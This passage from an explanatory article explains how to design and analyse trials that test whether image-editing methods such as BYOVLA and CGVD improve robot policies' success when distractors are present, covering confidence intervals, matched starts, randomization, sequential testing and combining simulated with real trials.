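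CGVD's simulated results are far more precise. The 95% interval for π0's success rate among 18 look-alikes is 36–50% without the edit and 71–83% with it. Song and colleagues ran the 200 episodes as 20 episodes for each of 10 random seeds, and episodes that share a seed may resemble one another. If outcomes within a seed have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 episodes give only as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 69, independent ones. The gain of 34.5 points would still be far too large to be explained by chance.

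CGVD's results with spoons of different colours are less certain because they come from ten separate comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. A cautious reader would therefore divide the 0.05 threshold by ten and require a *p*-value below 0.005. With 200 independent episodes per condition, the gains of 12, 14 and 16 points meet this stricter threshold, but the gain of 10 points doesn't.

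All 20 success rates in that comparison are also whole percentages, which is odd because rates from 200 episodes can fall on half points. If odd and even success counts were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Rounding may explain it, although other results in the same paper, such as 77.5%, include half points. If the experimenters ran only 100 episodes per condition, none of the ten gains would pass the stricter threshold.

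### The conditions to compare

Comparing the robot with and without the edit in a changed scene shows only part of what an owner needs to know. A full test has five conditions:

- the familiar scene without the edit, which gives the nominal performance;
- the familiar scene with the edit, which shows whether the edit does harm when there is nothing to fix;
- the changed scene without the edit;
- the changed scene with the edit;
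- the changed scene with every irrelevant region edited, which shows whether selecting regions is worth the effort.

The table shows which of these conditions the developers of four methods report success rates for.

| Method | Familiar, no edit | Familiar, edited | Changed, no edit | Changed, edited | Changed, everything edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CGVD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its normal behaviour |
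| ReOI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its normal behaviour |

The missing test matters for BYOVLA because the method might edit the image even when the counter is empty. GPT-4o would probably list the white wall as irrelevant, and BYOVLA might then repaint it, even though the wall appeared in Octo's training images.

ReOI has no reported success rate in the familiar kitchen, so it's unclear how much of the lost performance it recovered by succeeding in seven of ten trials. Mirjalili and colleagues tested ARRO under the first four conditions, but only with policies trained on edited images.

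CGVD provides the best evidence that an edit does no harm in a familiar scene. If the 200 episodes with no distractors are independent, the 95% intervals rule out losses of more than about 2 points under the simple instruction and 5 points under the complex one. However, CGVD had little to edit in these scenes.

Small drops in success rate are hard to detect on a physical robot. Showing that an edit lowers Octo's nominal success rate from 67% to 62% would take about 1,400 trials per condition. A developer with 30 trials can only rule out a large drop, and should report the confidence interval instead of writing that the edit had no effect.

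### Matching, shuffling and recording trials

Some starting positions are much harder than others. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five fixed starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to start more often from the easy positions, it would have looked far better than the other.

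The experimenter can fix this by running both conditions from the same starting positions. On a physical robot, they can overlay a saved camera image on the live one and move the carrot until the two match. In simulation, using the same random seed reproduces the start exactly.

Matching also allows a more sensitive analysis. Suppose the robot succeeds from 12 of 30 starts without an edit and from 20 with it. Fisher's test, which ignores the matching, gives a *p*-value of 0.07. Suppose also that the edit turned nine failures into successes and one success into a failure, while the other 20 starts had the same outcome both times. If the edit had no effect, each of the ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time.

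The benefit depends on how well the start predicts the outcome. If the edit had turned 14 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, the totals would again be 12 and 20, but the *p*-value would be 0.12. Song and colleagues used matched seeds but report only the total success rates, so readers can't do this calculation for CGVD.

Matching the starting positions doesn't control for changes in the room. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy before and after a reorganisation of their lab. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation, but failed in all eight runs afterwards, which repeated four of the original starting positions. If they had tested the policy without image editing before the reorganisation and with it afterwards, they might have blamed the editing for the failures. Vincent and colleagues warn that fading daylight can cause the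 same problem more gradually during a long series of trials.

The experimenter should therefore mix edited and unedited trials within one session. Software can randomize their order for each starting position. It can also hide the order from the person scoring the trials, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend for comparing policies. Hiding it is fairly easy with an image edit, since the robot and the table look the same either way. The delay from editing could reveal which trials are edited, but adding the same pause to unedited trials would fix that.

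Scoring needs a written rule because observers can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. Three members of the Kress-Gazit team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. For the carrot task, the rule should specify whether a carrot that touches the plate and rolls off counts as a success, and whether the arm may knock over a bottle on the way. The team suggests that someone other than the evaluator write the rule, because this exposes unclear wording.

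The type of failure can be more informative than the success rate. In one test, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, which is no meaningful difference. But the first usually failed by missing or dropping the bar, while the second picked it up every time and failed by putting it in the wrong place.

Hancock and colleagues name each policy's most common failures but don't count them. Octo's two usual failures, closing the gripper too early and missing the carrot, still occurred with BYOVLA. BYOVLA's probe ignores the gripper command, so the method may have reduced only the misses. Failure counts would show whether it also reduced early closing. For methods that remove objects from the image, the trial record should also include every collision, even in successful trials.

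### Deciding when to stop

Running 20 trials, finding a *p*-value of 0.08, and then running 20 more raises the rate of false alarms, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Testing at two equally spaced points raises the rate from 5% to about 8%, and testing at five raises it to about 14%. The simplest protection is to fix the number of trials in advance and run the test once.

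A sequential test lets experimenters check the results repeatedly but requires stronger evidence at each check. In STEP, the sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, experimenters choose the acceptable rate of false alarms and the maximum number of rounds before the first trial. For an image edit, each round would consist of one edited and one unedited trial. STEP spreads the allowance for false alarms evenly across the rounds, so 5% over at most 100 rounds adds 0.05 percentage points per round. From this, software calculates in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each round.

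STEP saves many trials when the two success rates are far apart. In one test, a policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of 50 trials with familiar objects and 28% of 50 trials with unfamiliar ones. With a limit of 200 rounds, STEP would have reached a decision after 9. In another test, further training improved a towel-folding policy from 56% to 92%, and STEP would have needed 21 rounds with the same limit.

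If STEP reaches its trial limit without a decision, the evidence was too weak to reach one, and the edit may still have an effect. STEP also requires each trial to be scored as either a success or a failure. It tracks only the total successes in each condition, so it doesn't benefit from matched starts. An experimenter with well-matched trials may do better with a fixed number of trials and the paired analysis.

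### More scenes or more trials

Since each BYOVLA test used a single arrangement of distractors, even a very precise success rate would say little about other kitchens.

Success rates can differ greatly between scenes that look equally unfamiliar to a person. The ice-pouring robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials in one new scene but only 4 of 50 in another, where a second red object was in view. Vincent and colleagues stress that their bounds hold only for the environment where the trials took place.

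Suppose an edited policy succeeds 60% of the time on average, but its true rate varies between kitchens with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *m* kitchens and *k* trials in each, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(0.04/*m* + 0.20/(*m* · *k*)),

where 0.04 is the variance between kitchens and 0.20 the average variance within one. The table shows three ways to spend 100 trials.

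| Kitchens | Trials in each | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±40 |
| 10 | 10 | ±15 |
| 100 | 1 | ±10 |

More trials in a single kitchen cannot bring the margin much below 39 points. Few laboratories have ten kitchens, but a toy kitchen is easy to rearrange. In the experiments by Snyder and colleagues, software chose distractors at random from a list of fruit, sponges, cubes and other objects, and also chose where to place each one. Running each random arrangement once with the edit and once without would give matched trials across a wide range of scenes.

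A method must also be tested on arrangements that were not used to tune it. BYOVLA and the method in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* were both tuned partly in the test kitchen, so they may do worse elsewhere. A developer can measure any drop in performance by tuning the method in one kitchen, then running the counted trials in another without changing any settings.

CGVD has a different kind of advantage because it gets the robot's exact outline from the simulator. Removing the robot's protection altogether lowered performance by only 4.5 points, but with 200 episodes per version, the true drop could be as large as 13 points. Song and colleagues could have measured the effect of an imperfect outline directly by having SAM 3 find the robot in the simulated images.

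### Combining simulated and real trials

A simulator can supply thousands of scenes, but its success rates may differ from those on a physical robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They recreate each real scene in the simulator, run the policy in both, and measure the average difference. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real success rate is

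(average of real − simulated outcomes over *n* matched scenes) + (average simulated outcome over *N* further scenes).

Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 30 real scenes and in 21 of their simulated copies. The simulator overstates the success rate on these scenes by 10 percentage points. If the robot then succeeds in 74% of 1,000 further simulated scenes, the corrected estimate is 64%. The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the 74% and the 10-point correction, and it remains valid even if the simulator is inaccurate. The real scenes must be a random sample of the scenes the owner cares about, so 30 trials in one kitchen would not qualify.

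With this method, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials in tests with a diffusion policy and π0. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. A simulator can narrow the interval only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes has a lower variance than the real outcomes. At a success rate of 60%, the outcome of one real trial has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the simulator is right on average, the variance of the difference equals the share of scenes in which the simulator and reality disagree, so that share must be below 24%.

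CGVD would be a good candidate for this method, since all its results come from simulation. Song and colleagues argue that the image processing faces little risk in moving to a physical robot, because SAM 3 and LaMa were both trained on real photographs. Their argument doesn't cover how π0 would react to LaMa's patches in a real camera image. A few dozen real trials, each paired with a simulated copy and run with and without the edit, would begin to measure that reaction.
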